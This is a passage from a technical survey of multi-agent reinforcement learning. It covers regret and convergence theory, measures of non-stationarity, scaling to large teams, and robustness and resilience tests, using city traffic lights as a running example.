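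Ordinary regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, which can also hide a large loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, suppose the opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, then always defects. An agent that defects for ten rounds receives 0 once and −3 nine times, for a total of −27. No fixed policy would have earned more against those same moves, so the agent's ordinary regret is zero. But if the agent had always cooperated, the opponent would have kept cooperating, and the agent would have earned −10. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) therefore uses policy regret, which compares the agent's return with what a fixed policy would have earned once the opponent had reacted to it. In this example, the policy regret is 17, the difference between −10 and −27.

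They found that the opponent's memory and consistency determine whether low policy regret is possible. S is the number of states, A the number of the learner's actions, H the episode length and T the number of episodes:

| Opponent | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Remembers all the learner's past policies | Can grow in proportion to T |
| Remembers a limited number, but may change how it reacts | Can be at least of order √(T(SA)^H) |
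| Limited memory and a fixed way of reacting | Can grow in proportion to T until about A^(HS) episodes |
| The same, and reacts similarly to similar policies | Order √T is achievable |

With two actions, ten states and five steps, A^(HS) is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ episodes.

### Where learning does converge

The positive results restrict the game, the comparison or the way agents use what they have learned.

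In two-player zero-sum games, Bai and colleagues proved that their Nash V-learning algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of episodes that grows with the sum of the two players' action counts. Each player can run the algorithm separately, using only what it observes during normal play. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) cites other proofs that independent policy-gradient and Q-learning methods converge in zero-sum games. These results don't contradict the spiral in matching pennies, because convergence depends on the exact update rule.

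In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium is easier to find than a best response to one fixed opponent. An equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent, so the learner never has to work out the opponent's hidden rule. But it may not exploit a weak opponent. In an example by Liu and colleagues, an opponent plays rock for the first half of a series and paper for the second. Always playing paper would win every game in the first half and draw the rest, while the equilibrium policy, which picks moves at random, averages a score of zero.

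Another favourable class is the Markov potential game. In such a game, when an agent changes its policy, its own return changes by the same amount as a single function common to all agents. The simplest case is a team with a shared reward and a full view of the state, where this function is the team's return. According to *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), independent policy-gradient methods converge to Nash equilibria in these games, but guarantees for a finite amount of learning are much harder to obtain.

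Learning agents can converge to a poor result. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 5, if both agents start out choosing A with probability below 1/3, gradient steps lead both to B, and they earn 5 instead of 10. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) analyses a similar threshold in a repeated Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff but cooperating alone gives the lowest. Once the probability of cooperation falls below a critical level, ordinary gradient learning does not restore it.

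For games with arbitrary rewards, V-learning reaches a weaker standard, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint policies in which no agent would gain by committing to a policy of its own before the draw, though an agent might gain by deviating once it knew which joint policy was drawn. As Foster and colleagues describe the method, the agents first learn independently and then use shared random bits to draw from the policies they played during learning. The guarantee therefore applies to the stored policies together with the shared draw. Under the PPAD assumption, Foster and colleagues' theorem implies that the policies V-learning plays while learning do not give every agent sublinear regret.

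*Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) shows that every player can achieve sublinear regret if all of them run the same optimistic algorithm. This is compatible with the hardness theorem because the paper compares each player only with Markov alternatives. That restriction matters because an opponent may use many different Markov policies over many episodes, and a policy with memory can use its early moves to work out which one it is facing. When players observe only the losses they encounter, and can reach every state often enough, total regret over T episodes grows as T^(8/9), ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the average regret takes about 512 times as many episodes.

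In 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues allowed history-dependent alternatives, with agents that share no policies, rewards or random bits. For episodes of H steps, their error bound after T episodes falls as T^(−3/(3H+1)). With H = 10, halving the bound takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. In discounted games, distant rewards count for little, so they could ignore the distant future and achieve a running time between polynomial and exponential. They also proved that no polynomial-time method achieves the same accuracy in every discounted game, assuming problems in PPAD are exponentially hard.

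### What worst-case hardness means in practice

A hardness theorem shows that no efficient method succeeds on every game in a class. A developer therefore cannot justify trust in a team by claiming that its training algorithm converges in general. The claim must be limited to settings that meet some condition, such as zero-sum rewards, a potential function, or limits on how the partners behave.

But the theorem does not show that learning will fail on the game a developer cares about. Researchers deliberately built puzzles into the hard games, and there is no obvious reason to expect a noisy parity problem in the queues of a traffic network. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with size, so they may have little bearing on a small, fixed problem. Foster and colleagues themselves note that learned agents have approached or surpassed human performance in Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy.

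Most convergence proofs assume that agents observe the full state and store every value in a table, while deployed agents typically observe only part of the state and use neural networks. For example, a team of agents controlling traffic junctions with a shared reward is in theory a potential game, but each agent observes only nearby roads, so convergence proofs for potential games do not apply directly. Evidence about the team's reliability has to come mainly from repeated training runs and tests of the resulting policies.

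### Measuring how fast the environment changes

Several groups have tried to measure non-stationarity. Erez and colleagues use path length, the total distance the other agents' policies move during training. A short path limits how much the effective transition function can vary, and their algorithm keeps the path short enough for the regret bound to hold.

*LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two indices for a group of agents that changes policy together. The policy divergence index adds up the largest change in each member's policy. The reward volatility index is the largest total reward, positive or negative, that agents outside the group receive in a single step. Both matter because a big policy change can do little damage if the outsiders have little at stake. The system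 uses both indices as feedback to a language model that writes demonstrations for the agents. The divergence index requires access to the agents' policies, so it suits a training laboratory better than a road shared with another company's vehicles.

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) uses as a signal how much the error that Q-learning corrects varies within an episode. The agents used Q-learning with shared parameters to learn to reach one goal on square grids of 8 to 32 cells a side. Across 19 combinations of grid size and crowding, each run with 50 random seeds, high success and a steady signal occurred together only on small, sparsely filled grids.

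This index is an imperfect proxy because the gap can also vary with random exploration or congestion. Yamaguchi scales the index by the highest variance in the study, so its values can't be compared across studies. Removing the agents' identity labels made the signal low and flat, which Yamaguchi attributes to drift disappearing. But a shared policy still changes as it trains, so the effective transition function may still be changing even when the signal is flat.

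Agents' changing policies can also distort the results of researchers' statistical tests. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a permutation test, which compares data with shuffled copies, gave false positives in 200 out of 200 cases on complete training records of neural-network agents. Leaving out the early period, when exploration was declining, reduced the false-positive rate to 1.5%.

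### How well do the remedies work?

A centralised critic removes part of the problem by taking every agent's action as input. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 5, it learns one value for each joint action. These values do not depend on the partner's policy, so old experience remains valid. In longer games, however, the critic's estimates include later rewards, which depend on policies that are still changing. The actor also has to choose without knowing the partner's action, so its better choice still depends on q. Duan and colleagues add that the critic's estimation errors worsen as the team grows.

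Opponent modelling estimates the other agents' policies from their past behaviour. To respond well in the same game, an agent needs to know whether q is above or below 1/3. Near that threshold, an estimate from the last 10 moves has a standard error of about 0.15. Using the last 100 moves reduces the error to about 0.05, but some of those moves may come from an old policy. Lin and colleagues identify this drift as one difficulty. The other is that each agent is modelling agents that are modelling it, which leads to guesses about guesses with no obvious end.

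Their alternative is to write policies as computer code that other agents can read. A language model revises one agent's code in response to the others' code, using the game's results and software tests as feedback. Lin and colleagues report success in simple coordination games and in Level-Based Foraging, a cooperative task on a grid. Agents that read each other's code don't have to infer policies from moves, but every partner has to disclose its code, and competitors may refuse. As the hardness result for revealed policies shows, an agent that knows another's policy may still find it hard to compute a good response.

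When agents learn on several timescales, some update more slowly than others, so the fast learners face a nearly fixed environment. In the extreme case, only one agent learns at a time, and each stage becomes a single-agent problem. The stages can still cycle. In matching pennies, for example, the best response to a player who favours heads is to show one face every time. The other player then switches to the face that beats it, and the two keep switching in turn forever.

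Online change detection is meant to signal when agents should stop relying on old experience. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) tested a detector called Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), which monitors the team's return after each episode. PPR averages the last eight returns, measures how sharply that average has been moving, and compares the ten newest measurements with earlier ones. At the paper's settings, it raises an alarm only if the two groups barely overlap.

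In the two-agent test task, a speaker saw the colour of the goal and sent a message, and a listener had to move to the matching landmark. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the experimenters changed either the reward or the landmark colours. They ran each scenario three times and compared PPR with two simpler versions, one that tested the averaged returns directly and one that tested the raw returns.

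| Change and detector | Average delay, in episodes | Alarms before the change | Extra alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, PPR | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Reward, averaged returns | 104 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| Reward, raw returns | 18,424 (detected in 1 of 3 runs) | 0 | 0 |
| Colours, PPR | 262 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| Colours, averaged returns | 52 | 300.3 | 295.7 |
| Colours, raw returns | 4,178 (detected in 1 of 3 runs) | 0.3 | 0 |

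The averaged-return detector had the shortest delays, but they are weak evidence of detection. It raised about 300 false alarms in the first 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, and random alarms at that rate would also "detect" the change after about 67 episodes. PPR did better than chance in this sense, because its false alarms came only about once every 2,000 episodes. But it raised about as many alarms before the change as after it, so a single alarm would give an engineer little reason to conclude that something had changed.

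The results also depend heavily on the settings. In the colour scenario, averaging over ten returns instead of eight raised the delay from 262 episodes to 1,100. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared settings on the same three runs they used for the main colour result, so the chosen setting may do less well on new runs. They also did not test a change in a partner's policy. A partner that learns gradually might never produce the sudden shift in returns that PPR detects.

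### Change during training and after deployment

Freezing every policy at the end of training stops the agents from changing one another's environment. Each agent's effective transition function then stays constant as long as the physical environment does. Training may have stopped at a poor point in a cycle, but the operator can discover this by testing the frozen team, because the same team will be deployed.

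New partners can bring the problem back. A frozen partner from a separate training run, a case covered in a later section, changes the effective transition function once, but a partner that is still learning changes it repeatedly. Suppose a city freezes the lights at its nine junctions while those in a neighbouring district continue to learn. The traffic arriving at the boundary will shift with each update in the district, so the city's test results from last month may no longer reflect how its own lights perform.

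The city could let its lights learn too, but then each system would be adapting to another that keeps changing, and the lights would no longer use the policies the city tested before deployment. Early mistakes could also do lasting harm if they affect how the other system behaves later. An agreement between the two operators might help more. Based on the theory, it would be useful for the agreement to require each operator to disclose every new policy and to limit how much any one update can change it. These terms would not guarantee good performance, but they would make it easier to know when the old test results no longer applied.

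## What happens as the number of agents grows?

If a city extends learned control from nine junctions to several hundred, the number of joint actions, the resources needed for learning, and the number of ways the team can fail all grow. They grow at different rates, and a method that limits one may not limit the others.

### Three kinds of growth

If each of N agents has k actions, there are k^N joint actions. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have 9,765,625. The 25-junction network described earlier, with five phases at each junction, has about 3 × 10¹⁷. A table with one value for every state and joint action soon becomes too large to store, let alone to learn from experience.

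How much a team must learn depends on how much its agents affect one another. If ten agents had no influence on each other, each could learn the values of its own five actions, and the team would need 50 values per state instead of nearly ten million. Most methods for large teams are designed to get close to the smaller number without losing the interactions that matter.

A task is more likely to fail when more agents must act correctly at once. If a task needs 100 agents to all act correctly, and each does so independently 99% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each agent would have to act correctly about 99.99% of the time.

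This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the task can tolerate five mistakes, the same agents succeed about 99.9% of the time. Agents that run copies of one policy may also make mistakes at the same time. In the extreme case, all 100 always err together, and the task succeeds 99% of the time, but every failure involves the whole team.

Adding agents also increases the communication load. *s³* (2026), which trains groups of language-model agents by cooperative reinforcement learning, points out that when every agent broadcasts to all the others, N agents produce N(N − 1) deliveries. That is 12 for four agents and 9,900 for 100. Each agent has more to read but can process no more text than before.

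### How many samples learning needs

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a learner with a simulator that it can start from any state and joint action. The obvious method is to sample every combination many times, estimate the transition function, and compute an equilibrium of the estimated game. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

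S × H⁴ × (A₁ × … × A_N) / ε²

where S is the number of states, H the number of steps in an episode, Aᵢ the number of actions agent i has, and ε the most that any agent could still gain by deviating. The product in brackets is the number of joint actions, so the cost grows exponentially with the number of agents. Researchers call this the curse of multiagency.

Better methods avoid needing a number of samples that grows with the product of the agents' action-set sizes. One algorithm, Q-FTRL, chooses its samples adaptively, from each agent's point of view separately, and the number it needs grows with the sum of those sizes instead. Chen and colleagues also show that any method that succeeds on every game needs a number of samples at least proportional to the size of the largest single action set.

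| Method or bound | Dependence on the action sets | Ten agents with five actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling every joint action | Product | 9,765,625 |
| Q-FTRL | Sum | 50 |
| V-learning | Largest | 5 |
| Lower bound | Largest | 5 |

V-learning matches the lower bound in this respect, although the number of episodes it needs grows faster with episode length. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *V-Learning* that it needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where A is the size of the largest action set. Adding an eleventh agent with five actions therefore leaves this bound unchanged, apart from logarithmic factors. Each agent stores one value per state, V(s), instead of one per state and joint action. It picks its own actions with a rule designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily, so it never has to work out which combination of the others' actions produced a result.

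Outside two-player zero-sum games, the drawback is the weaker standard from the previous section, the coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no agent gains by ignoring the shared draw, but one may gain by deviating after seeing it. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each can keep left, keep right or stop. They earn 10 each if both keep left or both keep right, and −10 each if they choose different sides. A robot that stops earns 0, and one that moves past a stopped robot earns 10. A shared draw assigns both robots the same action, which is left, right or stop with equal probability.

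A robot that follows the draw earns 6.7 on average. If it always kept left while the other followed the draw, it would earn 3.3, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a robot told to stop knows that the other has stopped too, and it would gain 10 by moving. A correlated equilibrium rules out such gains. V-learning can also find a correlated equilibrium, but the bound then contains A² instead of A. Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general, no matter how many samples are available.

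The table also leaves out the states. If each of ten agents has five possible local states, then S is 9,765,625, and V-learning has to store a value for every one. It removes the exponential growth that comes from actions but not from states. Later work replaces V-learning's stored values with a function that generalises across states. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) does so for ordinary Markov games, and *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) gives the first such algorithms for games with an uncertain transition function. Both need the game to have a structure that the chosen functions can represent.

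### Central coupling and independent learners

Methods for large teams fall into three families. Central coupling handles all the agents jointly in some part of training, independent learning trains each agent separately, and abstraction replaces most of the other agents with a summary.

Centralised training with decentralised execution belongs to the first family, because the central critic or mixing network has to take in the whole team. A neural network avoids the giant table, since a critic for nine junctions with 79 observations each takes in about 700 numbers, not 134 million. But the team must still try enough joint actions to learn which ones work, and Carmona and Laurière (2026) note in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that this can take a lot of data. A critic built for nine junctions also has the wrong number of inputs for ten, so adding a junction usually means retraining.

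In *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks*, Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 120 papers published between 2015 and 2024. They describe a further problem with central control, the "lazy agent", which stays inactive while its teammates earn the shared reward. They see more promise in hierarchies, where a manager sets goals for a group whose members choose their own actions. But one hierarchical system they describe ran into difficulty with more than six lower-level controllers. *SCoUT* (2026) combines grouping with learned communication and trains directly on battles of 100 agents against 100, with ten groups on each side. Earlier results for structured communication on this task usually stopped at 64 against 64.

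Independent learning takes much less computation, because each agent's problem stays the same size no matter how many other agents there are. Its weakness is the changing environment described in the previous section, which matters most when the agents interact strongly.

Large systems need far less computation when their agents barely interact. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) trained two policies, one for each of two types of building, in under 27 minutes on an ordinary 16-core processor. The same two policies controlled systems of 7 to 1,000 buildings, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of agents. The method assumes separable dynamics, meaning that one agent's action does not change another's state. Traffic lights violate this assumption whenever a queue reaches the next junction, so the result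 is weak evidence about a road network of the same size.

### The mean-field approximation

The most common abstraction comes from physics, where researchers describe a gas by its average properties instead of following every particle. In a mean-field model, agent i's reward and next state depend on its own local state sᵢ, its own action aᵢ, and the distribution of the population:

R(sᵢ, aᵢ, μ) and p(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ, μ)

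where μ(x) is the share of agents in local state x. (Some versions add the distribution of actions.) With 100 agents and two local states, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to assign states to agents but only 101 possible values of μ, because only the number in each state matters. The learner then solves the problem for one representative agent facing an infinitely large population.

A real population is finite, so its distribution fluctuates around the predicted one. For a cooperative team of identical agents, Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bound the resulting error by a constant times

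(√X + √U) / √N

where X and U are the numbers of local states and actions. Four times as many agents halve the bound. In this respect the mean field is unlike the other methods, since it becomes more accurate as the team grows.

An agent may not need to observe the whole population. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) estimates the mean field from k sampled agents, with an error of about 1/√k.

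The approximation rests on two main assumptions. The first is that agents are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same rewards and dynamics, and swapping any two changes nothing for the rest. The second is that only the share of agents doing something matters, not the number. A doorway that admits one robot at a time breaks this assumption. If 10% of the robots want to use it, a team of ten has no queue, but in a team of 1,000, 100 robots have to take turns.

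When agents differ, a designer can sort them into classes and use one distribution for each class. Mondal and colleagues show that, for N agents split into K equally large classes, one version of the error bound scales as √(K/N). For the same number of agents, the bound is therefore twice as large with four classes as with one. If every agent is its own class, K equals N and the bound doesn't shrink as the team grows.

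Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, allow the agents within a group to differ and split the approximation error into two parts, one from the group's finite size and the other from the differences among its members. Larger groups reduce the first part but tend to increase the second, so the best grouping balances the two.

Their bound covers the average amount an agent could gain by deviating. If the average is 0.01 over 1,000 agents, a single agent could still gain 10, and that agent might be an ambulance in a population of taxis. *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (2026) finds a related difficulty in approximating long-run behaviour. When agents are identical, it is enough that the population returns quickly to its equilibrium after a disturbance, but when they differ, the model also needs conditions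 on how behaviour varies between types.

Even with identical agents, the mean-field error can be large. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) studies games in which each agent pursues its own reward. Its error bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, but can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, because the dynamics may amplify small fluctuations. A 1% difference in the population that doubles at every step exceeds 100% after seven steps. The paper also constructs games in which the mean-field solution stays badly wrong unless N is at least of order 2^H, which is about a billion agents for 30-step episodes. These are worst cases and do not arise when the population's dynamics damp fluctuations.

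### Local neighbourhoods

In a road network, an agent's position matters, so a single population average would discard useful information. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, instead ignore distant agents. In their model, an agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Influence therefore travels one link per step, and discounting reduces the weight of later effects. Each agent's value estimate can leave out everything more than κ links away, with an error of order ρ^(κ+1), where ρ is no larger than the discount factor γ.

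The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood rather than the whole network, so a thousand junctions need not be harder to handle than a hundred. But neighbourhoods grow quickly as they extend further. On a square grid where each junction has eight phases, a junction and its direct neighbours make five junctions with 32,768 joint actions. Including all junctions within two links makes 13 junctions with about 550 billion joint actions.

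The radius must therefore stay small, and the approximation is useful only if influence fades fast. With ρ = 0.3 and κ = 2, the error factor is 0.027. With ρ = 0.9 it is 0.73, which is too large for the approximation to be useful. If the goal is the long-run average reward, without discounting, influence does not automatically fade. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) relies on an explicit condition that limits how strongly distant agents affect one another. Gridlock spreading backwards through a city could violate this condition. Qu and colleagues' guarantee also covers only reaching a policy that small adjustments cannot improve much, which may not be the best policy.

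### Why fewer agents can be harder

Geng and colleagues argue that the number of agents is a poor measure of difficulty. What matters is how much the agents depend on each other, how much they need to communicate, and how varied their abilities are. The sizes of common test environments, taken from their survey, show how little the agent count reveals:

| Environment | Agents | Steps per episode |
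|---|---|---|
| StarCraft combat (SMAC) | 2–27 | 60–400 |
| Randomised StarCraft combat (SMACv2) | 5–20 | 200 |
| Google Research Football | 2–11 | 400–3,000 |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 2–3 | 400 |
| Traffic signals (CityFlow) | 16 or 2,510 | 180 |

How hard a task is also depends on how much it varies and how many other agents each agent must take into account. SMACv2 has smaller teams than the largest in SMAC, but it changes their composition and starting positions in every episode, and leading methods struggle with many of its scenarios. In a network of 2,510 traffic lights, each light interacts mainly with those nearby, whereas a footballer's best move may depend on every other player on the pitch.

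Longer tasks also make learning and coordination harder. If the reward arrives only at the end, the agents have to work out which of several hundred earlier steps earned it, as well as which agent did. Mistakes also accumulate over time in the same way as over agents. If ten agents must each act correctly ten times, they need 100 correct actions, so with a 99% chance of getting each one right they again succeed 37% of the time. Doubling the episode length multiplies the sample bound above by 16.

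A common remedy is to divide a long task into shorter subgoals. Geng and colleagues warn that many subgoals are still hard to coordinate across a large team. They found few methods that combine a hierarchy of agents with a hierarchy of goals, and few benchmarks that involve both large teams and long tasks. Their survey covers work up to 2024, and some experiments from 2026 are far larger than most environments in the table.

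### Experiments that change the team's size

Adding agents can improve performance at first and then reduce it. *MECoBench* (2026) tested teams of one to five agents, built on models that process images and text, in simulated physical environments. With a fixed number of steps, performance rose with team size, levelled off and then fell. Extrapolating from the smallest teams would therefore have predicted the wrong trend for the largest.

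*Theory of Scene* (2026) shows how a rule that works for one agent can fail for many. Its language-model agents draw on a shared pool of resources that regrows after each round. Two of the standard methods calculate that the pool can recover fully if half of it is taken. That amount is correct for a single agent, but the methods do not reduce it when others join. With 100 agents, more than 20% took too much under each of four standard methods. The proposed method divides the sustainable harvest by the number of agents, and almost none of its agents took too much at any population size from 5 to 100.

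In another task from the same work, agents succeed only if they all choose the same target in the same step. The standard methods did worse as teams grew from two agents to five, while the proposed method stayed near perfect. Neither this work nor *MECoBench* trained its agents jointly, so the results illustrate how adding agents can cause problems more than how often it would do so in a jointly trained team.

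Jointly trained policies have coped with modest changes in team size. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) trained four agents to collect objects, then copied one agent's policy to every member of teams of three, four and five, with no further training. Compared with individually trained policies, the copies earned 3.60% less reward in the five-agent team and 7.07% less in the four-agent team, where the size had not changed. Copying one policy to every agent can therefore reduce reward more than adding an agent does, and the experiment gives little reason to expect similar results with 50 agents.

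*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies at team sizes inside and outside the training range. Its own method, in which a network generates a different behaviour for each agent, remained stable on every task, while the competing methods stagnated or lost performance. One other method could not be included because its design fixes the number of agents.

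The largest jump in scale is in *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which learns from recorded data and was tested on a battle with 10,000 agents. Training used between 25 and 200 agents to represent the population. Results stopped improving at about 100, and the difference between 100 and 200 was not statistically significant over five training runs. Five runs could miss a small difference, but the result fits the theory, since a sample of 100 describes a large population of similar agents fairly well.

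### From one size to another

A result for one number of agents is some evidence about another if the agents are interchangeable, each is affected only by averages or by near neighbours, and those local conditions stay the same. When a city adds junctions by extending its network outwards, conditions at the existing ones change little. But adding robots to the same warehouse floor makes it more crowded, so every robot meets situations that were rare in training. Crowding also mattered in Yamaguchi's grid experiments, described in the previous section.

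A rising average return does not show that a larger team is trustworthy, because more agents give rare mistakes more chances to occur. Suppose each traffic light makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of its decisions, independently of the others. At least one light makes such a mistake in about 0.9% of steps with nine lights, and in about 26% with 300. If a single mistake can block a main road, a problem that was rare in a nine-light trial would be routine in a 300-light network.

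The city would therefore need to test the system at several sizes, including the one it intends to use, and record serious failures as well as the average delay. A simulator makes these tests practical, but they are useful only if it reproduces the effects that appear at scale, such as queues that spread from one district to the next.

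## How well do trained teams withstand noise, faults and attack?

A city that has tested its traffic lights at full scale has probably done so with working detectors, dry roads and nobody trying to cause a jam. Some of these conditions will eventually fail once the lights are in use. Researchers have therefore deliberately disturbed trained teams, mostly in simulators and occasionally with real robots, and measured how much their performance dropped.

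### Where a disturbance can enter

| Entry point | Example in a network of traffic lights |
|---|---|
| Observations | A detector counts 3 waiting cars when there are 12 |
| Actions | A signal stays red after its agent has chosen green |
| Environment | Snow makes queues clear more slowly than in training |
| Messages | A neighbouring junction's report arrives late or altered |
| Training data | Someone tampers with the rewards from which the agents learn |
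| A teammate's policy | An intruder takes control of one junction |

Each of these disturbances can be accidental or deliberate. A sensor that fails at random will seldom give the most damaging reading at the most damaging moment, but an attacker will try to cause exactly that. Good results under random noise are therefore weak evidence that a team can withstand attacks. Tampering with training data changes the policy itself, while the other disturbances act on a policy that has already finished learning.

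### Robustness and resilience as two numbers

Many papers on learned teams use "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) distinguish them in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a city's power grid. The grid routinely has to cope with sensor noise, voltage fluctuations and local changes in demand, but an earthquake or a major short circuit may black out a large area whatever the controllers do. Robustness is how much of the supply the grid maintains during a disturbance, and resilience is how well it returns to normal afterwards.

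In the notation used so far, their definitions are

J_robust(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{s₀∼ρ₀} E_{π,u} [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

J_resilience(π) = E_{u∼U} E_{s_u∼ρ_u} E_π [ Σ_{t≥t_u} γᵗ rₜ ]

U is a distribution over disturbances, u is one disturbance drawn from it, and rₜ is the team's reward at step t. In the formula for robustness, the episode starts from an ordinary state s₀ and the disturbance acts throughout. In the formula for resilience, the episode starts at time t_u from s_u, a state produced by the disturbance, and nothing disturbs the team after that.

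Both formulas give returns, which mean little without the undisturbed return for comparison. Suppose a team of traffic lights gets a return of 100 normally, 60 while its detectors are noisy, and 95 when it starts from the jam that the noise caused. It keeps 60% of its normal performance during the disturbance and recovers to 95% afterwards.

These measures average over disturbances, unlike the worst-case definition given earlier, so a team that earns 90 under nine disturbances and nothing under a tenth still scores 81. The resilience score does not show how long recovery took. It also partly depends on robustness, because each team starts recovering from the state it was in when the disturbance ended. For example, a team that let only a short queue build up has less to clear.

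Two examples with pairs of small drones show that robustness and resilience do not always occur together. In one task, each drone had its own target, and slight noise disturbed both drones' observations. The drones reached roughly the right places but could not hold their positions. They flew normally once the noise stopped, so the team was resilient but not robust.

In the other task the drones shared a target, and the disturbance added more and larger obstacles. The drones managed this with only minor collisions. But when they restarted close to the target, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. They had usually started from farther away, so they had little practice with short approaches. (The paper's appendix appears to have the headings of these two cases the wrong way round.)

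### Thirteen disturbances and eighteen tasks

Li and colleagues trained teams with three algorithms: MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. The tasks came from four environments:

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents control | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Two hands that stack blocks, pass objects and so on | About 80 |
| Drones | 6 | Drones that fly to targets, sometimes among obstacles | About 1,600 |
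| Traffic | 3 | Signals in a 5 × 5 grid, or the speeds of cars in a line | About 1,000 |
| Voltage | 3 | 6, 22 or 38 solar inverters on a power network | About 200 |

Six of the 13 disturbances affected observations, through random noise, an attacker that picked the most misleading change at each step, or an attacker trained to do long-term damage. Each of these three types acted either weakly on all agents or more strongly on one. Another six affected actions in the same ways. The last changed the environment itself, for example the electricity demand or the cars' top speed, and its score was the worst result from 50 sampled variations.

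Each trained team took 27 tests: one undisturbed, 13 during a disturbance and 13 after it. There were about 3,060 trained teams, from 34 variants of the training settings, 18 tasks and five random seeds. Counting each test as an experiment gives 82,620 experiments. The work took about 230,000 hours of graphics-card time, or 26 years on a single card.

**Ordinary performance and robustness.** Teams that earned high returns without disturbances also tended to be robust and resilient under mild ones. This link weakened as disturbances did more damage, with a correlation between damage and weakening of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. A good score in an ordinary simulation is therefore reasonable evidence that a team can tolerate slight sensor noise, but poor evidence that it can tolerate a serious fault. Some of this weakening is expected, because when a disturbance ruins nearly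 every team, the remaining differences between teams are mostly chance, which no other score could predict.

Li and colleagues also found that robustness scores agreed less across the three categories of disturbance (observations, actions and environment) than within them. Agreement also differed significantly between disturbances to a single agent and disturbances to all agents. They conclude that robustness does not carry over from one category to another, or between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all.

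The evidence is stronger for the categories, because the test comparing one agent with all agents only just reached the usual threshold for significance (F = 4.36, p < 0.05). The sample sizes implied by the two tests, 156 and 144, suggest that the analysis counted each pair of disturbances twice, which would make both results look more certain than they are. Still, two robust training methods described below failed in these ways, which supports both conclusions.

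**Differences between algorithms.** No algorithm was significantly more robust or resilient overall. MADDPG performed better when actions were disturbed, probably because it adds random noise to actions throughout training, which gets its agents used to small errors. MAPPO and HAPPO performed better when observations were disturbed. A developer who tested only one type of disturbance could pick the wrong algorithm for a system that faces the other.

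The four environments that Li and colleagues call "real-world" are all simulators built on real data or on models of real robots. The study left out the traffic task based on an actual city, with 28 junctions in Monaco, because its agents don't all have the same kinds of observations and actions. The remaining traffic tasks are therefore less realistic than "real-world" suggests. Some of the environment changes, such as a different penalty for collisions, affect how a run is scored more than the conditions the agents face. The study did not disturb messages or training data, and it used only policy-gradient methods, so it has no results for VDN or QMIX.

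### How much depends on the training settings

Hyperparameters, the settings a designer fixes before training, such as the learning rate, affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks. That comparison depends on how widely the settings vary, because a wide enough range will make almost any setting look important. The learning rates ranged from a tenth of the default to ten times it.

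Changing one setting could alter undisturbed performance by up to 190%, robustness by up to 1,123% and resilience by up to 1,058%. These percentages are relative to the improvement that training with the default settings made over an untrained team, so if that improvement was small, even a modest change gives a very large percentage.

On average, three choices helped:

- saving the best version of a team instead of the last one (early stopping)
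- letting the critic learn faster than the actor
- using Leaky ReLU, a function inside the network that passes on a weak signal where the standard version outputs zero

Three common practices did harm on average: parameter sharing, generalised advantage estimation (GAE) and PopArt. GAE blends short-range and long-range estimates of how much better an action was than expected, and PopArt rescales the values that the critic learns to predict.

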